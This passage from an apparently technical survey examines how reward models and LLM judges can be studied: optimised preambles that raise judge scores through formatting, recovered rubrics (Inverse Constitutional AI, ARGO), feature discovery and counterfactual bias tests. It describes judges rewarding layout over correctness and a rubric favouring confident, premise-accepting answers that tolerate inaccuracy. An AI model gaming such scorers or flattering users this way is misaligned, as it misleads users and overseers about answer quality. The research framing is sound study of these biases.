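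The raters agreed fairly well (rank correlation 0.78), but an average over 240 ratings is imprecise. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 3 points, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of roughly 0.27. A true improvement of 0.64 is then unlikely, but a true improvement of 0.2 or 0.3 could have gone unnoticed.

The search therefore seems to have found something that Command R+ rewards and these raters did not. However, the raters were experts told to assess correctness and quality, and Lambert notes that raters in general favour certain formatting. Command R+ may have acquired a preference that many people show when they rate quickly but that careful experts set aside.

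Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the judge is rewarding layout. The answers written under preambles usually divide the reasoning into separate paragraphs with explanatory headings. In their example, Command R7B had to find the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. Without a preamble, it applied a formula in a few lines of plain working and got 7. With one, it set out numbered steps under headings, added a conclusion and got 10. Earlier research that they cite also found that judge models favour visually appealing answers whatever their content. Length alone is a weaker explanation, because Command R7B's maths score rose only to 3.88 when the researchers had it lengthen its finished answers.

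They offer layout as a hypothesis but did not test it separately. The triangle answer with headings also has an introduction and a closing sentence, so the two answers differ in more than layout. A controlled test would take the answers Command R7B has already written and change only their layout. An editor would remove the headings, numbering and paragraph breaks from the answers written with preambles and add similar ones to the answers written without preambles, leaving every calculation and result unchanged. The judge would then grade each version, original and edited, several times.

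If layout explains the whole gain, the stripped answers should fall from 6.51 to about 3.43 in maths, and the newly formatted ones should rise to about 6.51. If the stripped answers keep most of their advantage, the judge is rewarding something in the wording or the working. Averaging the scores separately for correct and incorrect answers would also show whether layout raises scores by a similar amount in both groups or mainly makes the judge overlook errors.

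### Preferences, quirks and real improvements

A preamble raises the score by changing the answer to one that gets a higher mark. A quirk of the candidate can explain why the answer changes, for example if an odd string happens to make one particular model write in numbered steps. The quirk doesn't explain the higher mark, which the new answer gets either because the judge prefers some feature of it or because it really is better. A single preamble can combine a quirk with either of these causes.

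Accuracy checks and human ratings can help show whether a higher score reflects a real improvement or only the judge's preference. For Command R7B, they suggest a preference. The evidence is thinner for the other two candidates, because the human raters saw only Command R7B's answers. Llama's reasoning score rose from 5.19 to 6.64, but the pooled accuracy figure is the only evidence on whether its reasoning improved. The gains under other judges don't rule out a preference, since several judges may share one.

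Applying an optimised prompt to a different candidate model tests whether it exploits a quirk of the original one, and RLRE's preambles transferred only in part. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) is a cleaner test because a solution to a chess puzzle is right or wrong, so no judge's preference is involved. The researchers applied the best prompt they had found for each of seven models, unchanged, to other models. One prompt found for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%. But the prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered the accuracy of five of the seven other models.

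A large gain with one candidate is therefore poor evidence that a prompt contains generally useful guidance. Some of the original gains may also be due to luck, because the researchers chose each prompt by its accuracy in a single run on the test puzzles.

### Why effective prompts can be unreadable

Researchers knew well before RLRE that an optimiser can find prompts that work but make no sense. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to choose a prompt one token at a time, using a frozen model's performance on a task as the reward. On seven text-classification datasets, their five-token prompts reached an average accuracy of 75.8%, compared with 68.6% for human-written prompts. One prompt learned for changing a sentence's sentiment was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When they restricted the search to fluent prompts, the score for preserving the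 sentence's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4.

Part of the explanation is the number of possible prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token prompts, and only a tiny fraction of them are readable. A search that rewards only performance does not favour readable ones, and RLRE's weak KL penalty hardly changes this.

Language models can also extract meaning from text that people can't read. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* that models process this text by filtering out noise and inferring the context from the words that remain. Models fine-tuned on unreadable versions of instructions performed about as well as those fine-tuned on the readable versions.

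Some of this meaning carries over between models. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes 100 prompts, most of them unintelligible, that researchers optimised on the model Vicuna to stand in for readable ones. They then tested these prompts on other models. For every model except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half of the prompts led to responses that GPT-4 rated as faithful to the original prompt.

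Models process optimised prompts somewhat differently from ordinary text. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that these prompts consist mainly of punctuation and relatively rare nouns, and that a small subset of a model's internal activations clearly distinguishes them from natural prompts.

Readable prompts can mislead as well. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, studied continuous prompts, which are lists of numbers that enter the model in place of the numerical representations of words. One common way to interpret such a prompt is to replace each position with the word whose representation is closest. The researchers trained prompts for GPT-2 to minimise

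task loss + γ · distance from a chosen text

where γ sets how much closeness to the text matters. They tried 62 texts that had nothing to do with the tasks. On four of five classification tasks, the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by 94% or more on average, while accuracy fell by 2% or less relative to an unrestricted prompt. One prompt classified film reviews by sentiment, yet its nearest words were a line of code for keeping a number within limits. Prompts whose nearest words correctly described the task did no better than prompts with irrelevant words.

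Khashabi and colleagues explain that each word is the nearest word to infinitely many points, so one text corresponds to a region of continuous prompts. A deep network can respond very differently to different points in that region. The mismatch between a prompt's nearest text and its effect was easier to produce in larger models. Producing it reduced accuracy on one task by a relative 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest.

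RLRE avoids this problem because its preambles consist of real tokens, so the candidate receives the same text that a person reads. But Khashabi and colleagues warn that a search for prompts that are both effective and readable can produce readable text that is irrelevant to the task. RLRE's preamble about version numbers looks like an example, although it came from a different kind of search.

### Searching for natural prompts

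Instead of looking for the prompt that produces a behaviour most reliably, an investigator can ask which prompts are likely to have led to it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train a language model, the investigator, for this purpose. It receives a response y and writes a prompt x that should make another model, m, produce y. Ideally, it would sample from the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each prompt once the response is known:

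p_m(x | y) = p_m(x) · p_m(y | x) / p_m(y)

Here p_m(x) is the probability that m assigns to the prompt as a piece of text, which measures how natural the prompt is. The factor p_m(y | x) is the probability of the response after that prompt, and dividing by p_m(y) makes the probabilities of all prompts add up to 1.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with the ending "over the lazy dog". One prompt asks the model to repeat those words, and another begins "The quick brown fox jumps". Suppose that the model produces the ending 95% of the time after the request and 80% after the opening, but that the opening is 100 times as probable as the request as a piece of text. A search for the most effective prompt picks the request, which shows only that the model can repeat what it reads. Under the posterior, the opening is 100 × 0.80 / 0.95, or about 84 times, as likely as the request, and it reveals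 an association that the model has learned.

Training the investigator p_θ maximises

average of log p_m(y | x) + β₁ · H(p_θ) − β₂ · H(p_θ, p_m)

The entropy H(p_θ) is the average of −log p_θ(x | y) and rewards variety. The cross-entropy H(p_θ, p_m) is the average of −log p_m(x) and penalises unnatural prompts. If both weights are 1, the whole expression equals

log p_m(y) − KL(p_θ ‖ p_m(x | y))

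The investigator can't change log p_m(y), so it does best by matching the posterior exactly. The optimal policy in RLRE has the same form, with the untrained generator's probability in place of p_m(x) and exp(R/β) in place of p_m(y | x). But RLRE uses a small β, so the score can outweigh naturalness.

The investigators in the experiments only approximate the posterior. In a test on ordinary web text, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1. With these weights, the optimal probability of a prompt is proportional to

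p_m(y | x)^(1/0.6) · p_m(x)^(0.1/0.6)

A prompt that is 100 times as natural then gets only about twice the weight, and the fox opening's advantage over the request falls from 84 to about 1.6. The researchers also sampled 25 prompts for each response and kept the most effective one, which favours effectiveness further.

The researchers first had Llama 3.1 8B continue a million web passages, then trained the investigator to predict each passage from its continuation. Next, they used preference training to favour prompts that made the given response more probable. After this step, the investigator often wrote prompts that copied much of the response. For a text about red pandas, its prompt contained most of that text. The researchers then repeated the preference training several times, each time penalising prompts like those from earlier rounds. One later prompt listed the animal's common names,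 size and weight, and another opened like a news report about research on red pandas.

They tested the result on 4,096 continuations of known passages. The score is a log-probability, so values closer to zero are better.

| Investigator | Average score of the best prompt | Variety of prompts (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After one round | −0.621 | 0.400 |
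| All four rounds combined | −0.528 | 1.432 |

Combining the rounds gave better prompts and more than three times the variety of a single round. High scores in such tests do not mean that the investigator has recovered the original prompt. In a separate test, where responses had to satisfy a written criterion, the investigator's prompts scored −0.70 on average, better than the −0.77 for the prompts that actually produced the responses.

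The method can also search for a behaviour described by a written criterion, without specifying the exact words of the response. A judge model, called the verifier, estimates whether a response meets the criterion. In one case, the response had to support the myth that the colour red angers bulls. The investigator wrote a question about the sights and sounds that matadors use to provoke the bull, and Llama replied that the cape's colour and movement stimulate the bull's instinct to attack. A curious person might well ask such a question, so the prompt gives some evidence of when the model repeats this misconception in ordinary use.

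The same approach could work for studying a scorer, with a high score as the behaviour and natural preambles as the prompts. The preambles would be easier to read than Llama's strings of letters, but a readable preamble could still raise the score through a quirk of the candidate. Li and colleagues list as a limitation that some investigators exploited flaws in the judge models that checked their success. Such exploits are false successes in their experiments, but they would be findings in a study of the judge itself.

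## Searching for written criteria that reproduce a reward model's choices

Since preambles are only indirect evidence about a scorer, researchers can instead search for a written description of what the scorer prefers. They give a candidate description to a judge model, have the judge compare pairs of responses, and count how often it picks the response the scorer ranked higher. They keep the description that produces the most agreement.

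In a preamble search, any string that leads the candidate to a high-scoring answer counts as a success, whereas written criteria have to sort ordinary responses, including poor ones, and lose credit whenever they favour a response that the scorer ranked lower. The search for criteria also works with choices made by people instead of a scorer, in which case the criteria describe those people's choices.

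### Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the process. They start with a set of choices and look for the constitution c that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

where p_o stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices that a language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match. The search has five steps:

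1. **Generation.** A language model reads one pair of responses and the annotator's choice, then proposes short rules that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this twice for each pair, and one of the two prompts asks only for bad traits that the annotator might have favoured.
2. **Clustering.** An algorithm groups rules with similar meanings.
3. **Subsampling.** The procedure keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
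4. **Testing.** The language model applies every remaining rule to every pair, and votes for one response or marks the rule as not relevant.
5. **Filtering.** The procedure drops rules that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few, usually five.

The last two steps matter most. When Findeis and colleagues replaced them with a random selection of rules, agreement fell in all four settings, in one case from 84% to 31%. A language model's explanation of a single choice seems unreliable until someone tests it on other choices.

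The main results compare a judge that follows the constitution with the same model asked simply to pick the better response.

| Choices to reproduce | Agreement without a constitution | Agreement with one |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tastes (cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry) | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite responses preferred | 100% | 92% |
| The same, with every choice reversed | 0% | 84% |
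| AlpacaEval, general human preferences | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, with every choice reversed | 27% | 66% |
| One regional group in PRISM, a dataset on values and controversial topics | 58% | 77% |

Only the AlpacaEval rows use held-out pairs, with 65 in each run. On these ordinary human preferences, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more often without the constitution than with it. Most of the agreement therefore comes from preferences GPT-4o already has, so high agreement on such data is weak evidence that the written principles are right.

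Reversing the choices avoids this problem because the judge has to act against its own inclinations. Agreement rose from 27% to 66%, but inverting each of GPT-4o's usual verdicts reaches 72%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may put the model into an "opposite persona", which picks worse responses even where no principle applies. The test with cats and lemon ice cream is more convincing, because a general preference for good or bad answers doesn't help there. However, the researchers built those 30 pairs from exactly three rules, and real preferences are rarely that simple.

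The method can also help find biases. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. A principle favouring numbered lists matched people's choices 73% of the time on AlpacaEval, 72% on PRISM and 62% on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. One favouring neutrality over information matched 58% of choices on PRISM but 41% on Chatbot Arena.

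A rule in favour of "overly lengthy" responses matched about 57% of choices on both PRISM and Chatbot Arena. The model treated that rule as relevant to 97% of the pairs, which can't all have contained an overlong response, so it was probably choosing the longer response in each pair. The votes are therefore better evidence that people like longer responses than that they like padding.

Later methods also generate criteria and then test them. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports that its search settled on about 60 candidate criteria after 70 preference pairs, which it then organised under five headings. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a model that writes criteria for each pair from the differences between the chosen and rejected responses, and keeps them only if a judge using them makes the original choice. This check removes criteria that contradict the choice, but it can't detect ones that fit a single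 pair and fail on others.

### ARGO

Sodhi and colleagues apply the idea to reward models at OpenAI. Their method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), trains a language model to write a rubric that brings a judge's preferences close to the reward model's. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, it minimises

average of KL( rm(y₁ > y₂ | x), llm(y₁ > y₂ | x, rubric) )

Here rm is the probability that the reward model gives to y₁ being the better response, and llm is the probability that the judge gives to it when it follows the rubric. If those probabilities are p and q, the KL divergence for one pair is

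p · log(p / q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Suppose that the reward model gives y₁ a 73% chance.

| Judge's probability for y₁ | Divergence | Same winner as the reward model? |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.11 | No winner |
| 95% | 0.26 | Yes |
| 27% | 0.46 | No |

The agreement measure in Inverse Constitutional AI would score 73% and 95% equally. ARGO penalises the judge more for being far too confident in the right winner than for expressing no preference, so a good rubric has to reproduce close calls as well as clear ones.

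Training repeats four steps:

1. The rubric writer produces several candidate rubrics. Each typically contains criteria, a description of each criterion and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge, a reasoning model that never changes, applies each rubric to a set of training pairs. The rubric's score is the average closeness of the judge's preferences to the reward model's.
3. A reinforcement learning update makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
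4. The procedure reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the writer's instructions to include feedback on what worked and what didn't.

The loop resembles the training of a preamble generator, except that the reward is agreement rather than the judge's score. Unlike Inverse Constitutional AI, which tests principles one at a time, ARGO scores the whole rubric, including any rules for combining the criteria.

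Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on the reward models for their user-like and expert raters. The rubric for the user-like raters ranks relevance first, concrete deliverables ("Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies") second and accuracy fourth. It also lists apparent biases towards answers that accept the user's premise and confirm the user's view in a confident tone, and against answers that refuse to guess. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on this kind of reward signal could produce a model that delivers exactly what the user requested but makes more of it up, and they compare the risk to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

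According to the experts' rubric, refusals should be under 60 words and contain no elaborate apologies. The rubric allows a small figure of speech about the model's abilities but penalises a false claim to have acted, such as "email sent". It also rates one well-chosen question above a partial answer based on a guess.

These details are plausible, but the evidence for each one is weaker than the evidence for the rubric as a whole. The reward depends on the complete rubric, so a line can be kept because the other lines earn a high reward. Sodhi and colleagues do not report testing whether agreement falls when the remark about minor inaccuracies is deleted, which would be a simple first check. They also do not report how often the judge agrees with the reward model without a rubric. Accuracy improved during training, so the search did find rubrics that helped, but the judge's own preferences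 may account for much of the final accuracy, as they did for GPT-4o on AlpacaEval.

For the user-like reward model, that final figure was about 76%, against about 64% for rubrics fitted to the users' raw choices. If Sodhi and colleagues tested each kind of rubric against its own kind of label, noise in the test alone could explain most of the gap. Suppose that a rubric matches the reward model on 76% of pairs, that users pick the reward model's favourite 73% of the time, and that the two kinds of mismatch are unrelated. The rubric then matches the users on

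0.76 × 0.73 + 0.24 × 0.27 ≈ 62%

of pairs. The very same rubric would score 76% on one test and 62% on the other. The comparison does show a practical advantage of fitting to a reward model, which is that its labels are easier to reproduce.

Sodhi and colleagues also studied a reward model for web pages, trained on people's judgements of which page looked better. The pages in each pair had the same content but different visual designs. The recovered rubrics gave most weight to content quality, layout and typography, and less to usability and whether the page worked. Consistent with these weights, in one pair the reward model preferred the page with the stronger layout even though its buttons were broken. The raters compared pages on aesthetics, so the reward model had little opportunity to learn that broken buttons matter. The rubrics can show developers this gap before they use the reward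 model to train a policy that builds websites.

ARGO's rubrics changed form during training. In the first 200 steps on the experts' reward model, they contained elaborate overrides, such as capping the overall score at 3 for an invented citation. Between steps 200 and 599, the rubrics gave each criterion a percentage weight, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. After step 600, most of the caps and weights disappeared, leaving the judge to determine how to combine the criteria. The rubrics' accuracy rose sharply at both transitions, which Sodhi and colleagues attribute to the rubrics becoming simpler and therefore harder to misapply. However, a person who reads the best rubrics learns which criteria count but not how the judge trades them off.

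### How principles combine

The missing part can determine which response is preferred. Suppose a user asks for three books on the history of tea. Response A names three suitable books but gives one wrong publication date. Response B explains accurately how to search a library catalogue but names no books. The constitution has two principles, to prefer concrete answers and to prefer accurate ones. A judge gives A 9 out of 10 for concreteness and 7 for accuracy, and gives B 3 for concreteness and 10 for accuracy.

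| Way of combining the principles | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One vote per principle | Tie, 1 to 1 |
| Follow the principle that predicted more of the earlier choices (say, concreteness) | A |
| Average the scores with equal weights | A, by 8 to 6.5 |
| Give accuracy three-quarters of the weight | B, by 8.25 to 7.5 |
| Equal weights, but cap any response with a factual error at 5 | B, by 6.5 to 5 |

All five rows follow the written principles. A remark such as "even if minor inaccuracies" settles this conflict in A's favour, but it doesn't define "minor", and a rubric can't cover every conflict.

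*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three roles: a discoverer proposes principles, an annotator decides which response each principle favours, and an executor turns those votes into a verdict. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the executor is a language model that reads the constitution and the two responses. Clifford and colleagues compared it with executors whose rules anyone can inspect, using six language models and human choices from AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They also tested ICAI+, a refinement that discards weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones after showing the discoverer where they succeeded and failed.

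| Executor | Accuracy on held-out choices, original principles | With ICAI+ principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Ensemble of trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |

Given the same original principles, the language model and the majority vote gave the same verdict on only 73.4% of pairs. Since exactly one of them is right on each disputed pair, the accuracies in the table imply that the language model was right on about 57% of those pairs and the majority vote on about 43%. The language model therefore combined the principles somewhat better than a majority vote did, but the constitution does not specify how it combined them.

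Clifford and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on both the constitution and the executor. A language model can ignore a vague principle, add its own criterion or use its own preferences to settle a conflict between principles. The training results are consistent with this. The majority vote's accuracy fell from 69.5% on training pairs to 60.7% on new ones, while the language model's fell only from 66.4% to 64.5%. Part of the majority vote's larger drop occurred because the selection procedure had chosen principles to suit it. But a language model that relies partly on its own preferences would also lose less accuracy when the principles fail to generalise.

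ICAI+ raised agreement between the two executors to 78.4% and nearly closed the gap in accuracy. Many of its principles include exceptions, such as following numerical constraints "unless it introduces factual inaccuracies or omits key elements". These exceptions state part of the rule for combining the principles. They also make each principle longer and harder to apply, and a list with enough exceptions to settle every conflict would no longer be a short summary.

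A decision tree shows explicitly how principles are combined, but a tree small enough to read can't represent every simple rule. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree reproducing a majority vote of d principles, with d odd, needs at least 2^((d − 1)/2) final branches, or 16,384 for 29 principles. Small trees therefore tend to rely on a few dominant principles, which may be why they did worse than counting votes.

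The annotators disagree as well. When two different models both considered one of the original principles relevant, they favoured the same response 72.2% of the time. A single model that repeated the task agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, so part of the disagreement is variation between runs, and the same is probably true of the disagreement between executors. Excluding the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, raises agreement between different models to about 75%. The remaining gap means that a principle's meaning depends partly on which model reads it.

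### Why agreement does not identify the criterion

A rubric can agree with a reward model merely because the feature it describes often occurs with the feature the model rewards. If the reward model always scores the longer response higher, and the longer response also contains more concrete examples in 85% of the test pairs, a rubric that rewards only concrete examples will agree with the model 85% of the time.

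More data of the same kind doesn't help unless some of the new pairs separate the two features. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the problem also applies to human choices. Their principles correlate with what annotators chose, but the researchers can't establish that any annotator had those principles in mind.

Different lists can also fit about equally well. Clifford and colleagues had two models derive constitutions from the PRISM data. DeepSeek v3.1's constitution reached 65.7% accuracy on held-out choices, and GPT-4o-mini's reached 66.0%. DeepSeek's principles included understanding the user's concern, attention to personal relationships and staying in character. GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to elaborate, practical advice on cash flow and more detailed cleaning steps. Someone who had seen only one list would have had no reason to suspect from its accuracy that the other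 existed. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the accuracies were so close, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

A principle that predicts choices can matter even if no annotator used it, because a reward model trained on those choices may learn it. Findeis and colleagues therefore recommend investigating the data when a harmful principle has high agreement with the choices. They add that a constitution without harmful principles is no evidence that the data are free of them, because the search covers only the principles that its language model generates.

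### Finding features before naming them

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) first finds numerical patterns in how paired responses differ, then uses a language model to describe them. Inverse Constitutional AI instead starts by having a language model put a possible reason into words, then tests it.

Movva and colleagues convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then compress the difference with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. They train a separate autoencoder for each dataset, with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. Another model applies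 the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the description if the model's answers correlate significantly with the feature. With that many pairs, a correlation of roughly 0.2 is enough, so a description can pass even if it fits its feature only loosely. The researchers recommend reading examples before relying on a description.

None of these steps uses the annotators' choices. The features describe how the paired responses differ, and therefore which preferences the data could reveal. Movva and colleagues call these measurable preferences. If the two responses in every pair are equally religious, the choices can't show whether people prefer religious or secular responses. The same limit applies to ARGO and Inverse Constitutional AI, but it isn't visible in their output, because a reader can't tell from a rubric whether a criterion had no effect or was never tested by the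 pairs.

To find expressed preferences, the features that go with being chosen, Movva and colleagues fit

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

where z is how strongly the feature distinguishes A from B, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ converts the sum into a probability. A β of 0.5 means that an increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds of being chosen by about 1.65, at equal length. Including ℓ keeps a feature from getting credit merely because it makes responses longer.

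A model that uses all the features predicts choices moderately well. Given one random pair in which annotators chose A and another in which they chose B, it assigns A a higher probability in the first pair 67% of the time, compared with 77% for a trained reward model and 50% for guessing. Some predictive information is lost, but the model combines the features using explicit weights, so no judge has to decide how to combine them. Movva and colleagues also report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI.

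One of the preferences that Inverse Constitutional AI missed, an aversion to refusals, is potentially dangerous. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, more than any other feature. Many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and the users had chosen the unsafe alternative. Annotators for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset had the opposite preference and favoured responses that deflected unethical requests. A reward model trained on a mixture of the two datasets would receive contradictory signals about refusals.

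Movva and colleagues then reversed the choice in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model on the changed data. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing scores 25%), with no measurable loss in the model's other abilities. This is stronger evidence than prediction alone, because changing the pairs that the feature had identified changed the reward model's behaviour in the expected direction.

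A feature can also be misleading. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. The annotators were probably rejecting digressions, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

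The averages can also hide minority preferences. Annotators in the same dataset generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. ARGO produces one rubric per domain. Sodhi and colleagues consider this too coarse where preferences vary with the type of task, and a single rubric would also miss such a minority.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. Their method is therefore poorly suited to checking the most worrying line in ARGO's rubric, which is about accepting minor inaccuracies in exchange for something concrete.

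## Testing a reward model with chosen responses

Anyone with access to the reward model could directly test the prediction in the line about minor inaccuracies by writing two answers that differ only in a small error and comparing their scores. This requires no raters and no judge to interpret a rubric. Choosing the responses is hard, because trying every possible answer is feasible only when the answers are extremely short, and two longer answers rarely differ in just one respect.

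### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Six of the models are based on Meta's Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and four on Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000. The tokens include word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. They limited the exhaustive search to single tokens because two-token answers would mean between 16 and 66 billion candidates per model.

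Two of the reward models come from the same developer, who trained them on the same preference data:

| Base model | Among the highest-scoring answers | Among the lowest-scoring answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder", "HOPE" | Words for violent crimes, "Hitler", slurs |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination" | Code fragments such as ".assertFalse", "homosexuals", "jihadists" |

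"Sonder", coined in 2012, means the realisation that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own. Both models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, and "homosexuals" ranked second to last among the Llama-based model's tokens. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in the rejected responses in the training data, but the search can't test this.

The researchers compared the reward models with people using EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. The models scored more than 7,000 items from the site. "Unconditional love" came first for five models, "Sports bra" for one and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another. On average, two reward models put roughly 78% of item pairs in the same order, while a reward model and the volunteers agreed on about 65%. Volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th, while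 the models ranked it around 6,600th. The comparison is loose because the volunteers see pictures, answer a slightly different question and aren't a representative sample.

The wording of the question also affects the scores, so someone who tries only one wording could easily mistake its effect for a stable preference. Many tokens score badly whether the question asks for the best or the worst thing ever, and a few score well under both, including "sonder" and evasive answers such as "depends", so the ranking for "worst" is not simply the reverse of the ranking for "best". When the question asks for the greatest or best thing, eight or nine of the ten models distinguish more sharply among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones. When it asks for the worst, the average pattern reverses, though only five models show the reversal.

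*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up by the same group, uses word lists from psychology and 54 versions of the question. Llama-based reward models rank words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based ones do, and Gemma-based models rank words about relationships higher. The difference is one of degree, since relationship words are on average more common than achievement words in both groups' ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models average five relationship words and no achievement words, while Llama-based models average 3.7 and 2.3. The base models' word probabilities show the same split before any reward training.

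More preference data can reduce the gap. When the researchers trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model identically on 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed in the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In their other runs, offsetting the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the Llama-based and Gemma-based models after 100,000 comparisons.

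A one-word answer has no reasoning or structure and can't be mostly right with one mistake, so it leaves out most of what people judge in a response. It also gives no context for a sensitive word. A very low score for a minority group's name as an answer to what the "greatest thing ever" is would be worrying, but it doesn't establish that a paragraph about the group's history would lose points. Testing that would require longer responses that differ only in which group they mention. Reward models also learn from comparisons of full responses, so a bare code fragment is unlike anything in their training, and its score may mean little.

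Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring sequences by repeatedly swapping tokens. The best single token for the small Gemma-based model scored about 4.6, while "** LIFE.", which adds a bold marker and a full stop, scored 9.4. Formatting may therefore matter as much as the choice of word. The longer sequences the search found have similar themes, but many are ungrammatical, so they aren't much closer to ordinary responses.

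### Changing one feature at a time

For longer responses, investigators use counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ in a single feature. Suppose a user asks how many pencils are left if someone fills 12 boxes with 8 pencils each and then gives away 20. The answer is 76. An investigator writes four responses and obtains these invented scores:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
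| Correct (76) | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Wrong (86) | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Within each row, extra length lowers the score by 0.8 points, and within each column, a correct answer raises it by 2 points. Now suppose that the investigator has only the short wrong answer and asks a language model to lengthen it. The language model adds a worked check and corrects the mistake. The score rises from 2.0 to 3.2, and under the Bradley-Terry model the new answer would win 77% of comparisons with the old one. The correction added 2 points and the extra length took away 0.8, but the investigator sees only the total and wrongly concludes that the reward model favours long answers. With accuracy held fixed, the longer answer would win only 31% of comparisons.

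In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five reward models, using school maths problems. For each problem they prepared a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer of similar length and a long correct answer (477 words). A reward model that responds only to accuracy should pick the long correct answer over the wrong one as often as it picks the shorter correct answer. An older model based on DeBERTa picked the shorter correct answers no more often than chance, but picked the long ones at a high rate. Several newer models had the opposite bias, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

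Fein and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, write the long versions, so some of the penalty may be for clumsy padding rather than length. This is a milder form of the problem in the pencil example.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by rewriting each response twice. A language model first rewrites the original response to add a feature, such as technical jargon, then rewrites the result to remove that feature. The researchers compare the two rewrites and ignore the original, so any change the model tends to make whenever it rewrites appears in both and largely cancels out.

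Rewriting twice doesn't help if adding the feature always changes something else too. In the researchers' example of a length edit, the short response says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol, so it's more specific as well as longer.

Edits are still worth the trouble because a pattern's presence in the training data doesn't show whether a model uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looked for superficial patterns in a dataset for training models to recognise whether one sentence contradicts another, such as an association between the word "never" and contradiction. It then edited such patterns out and checked whether the predictions of two classifiers trained on the same data changed. It confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, but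 RoBERTa on only six. These are text classifiers, not reward models, but a reward model could also fail to use some of the patterns in its training data.

### Measured biases of reward models and judges

Researchers have now measured many such effects. The table includes one earlier result, from Alazraki and colleagues' tests of the judge Command R+.

| Feature | Scorers tested | Result | Source |
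|---|---|---|---|
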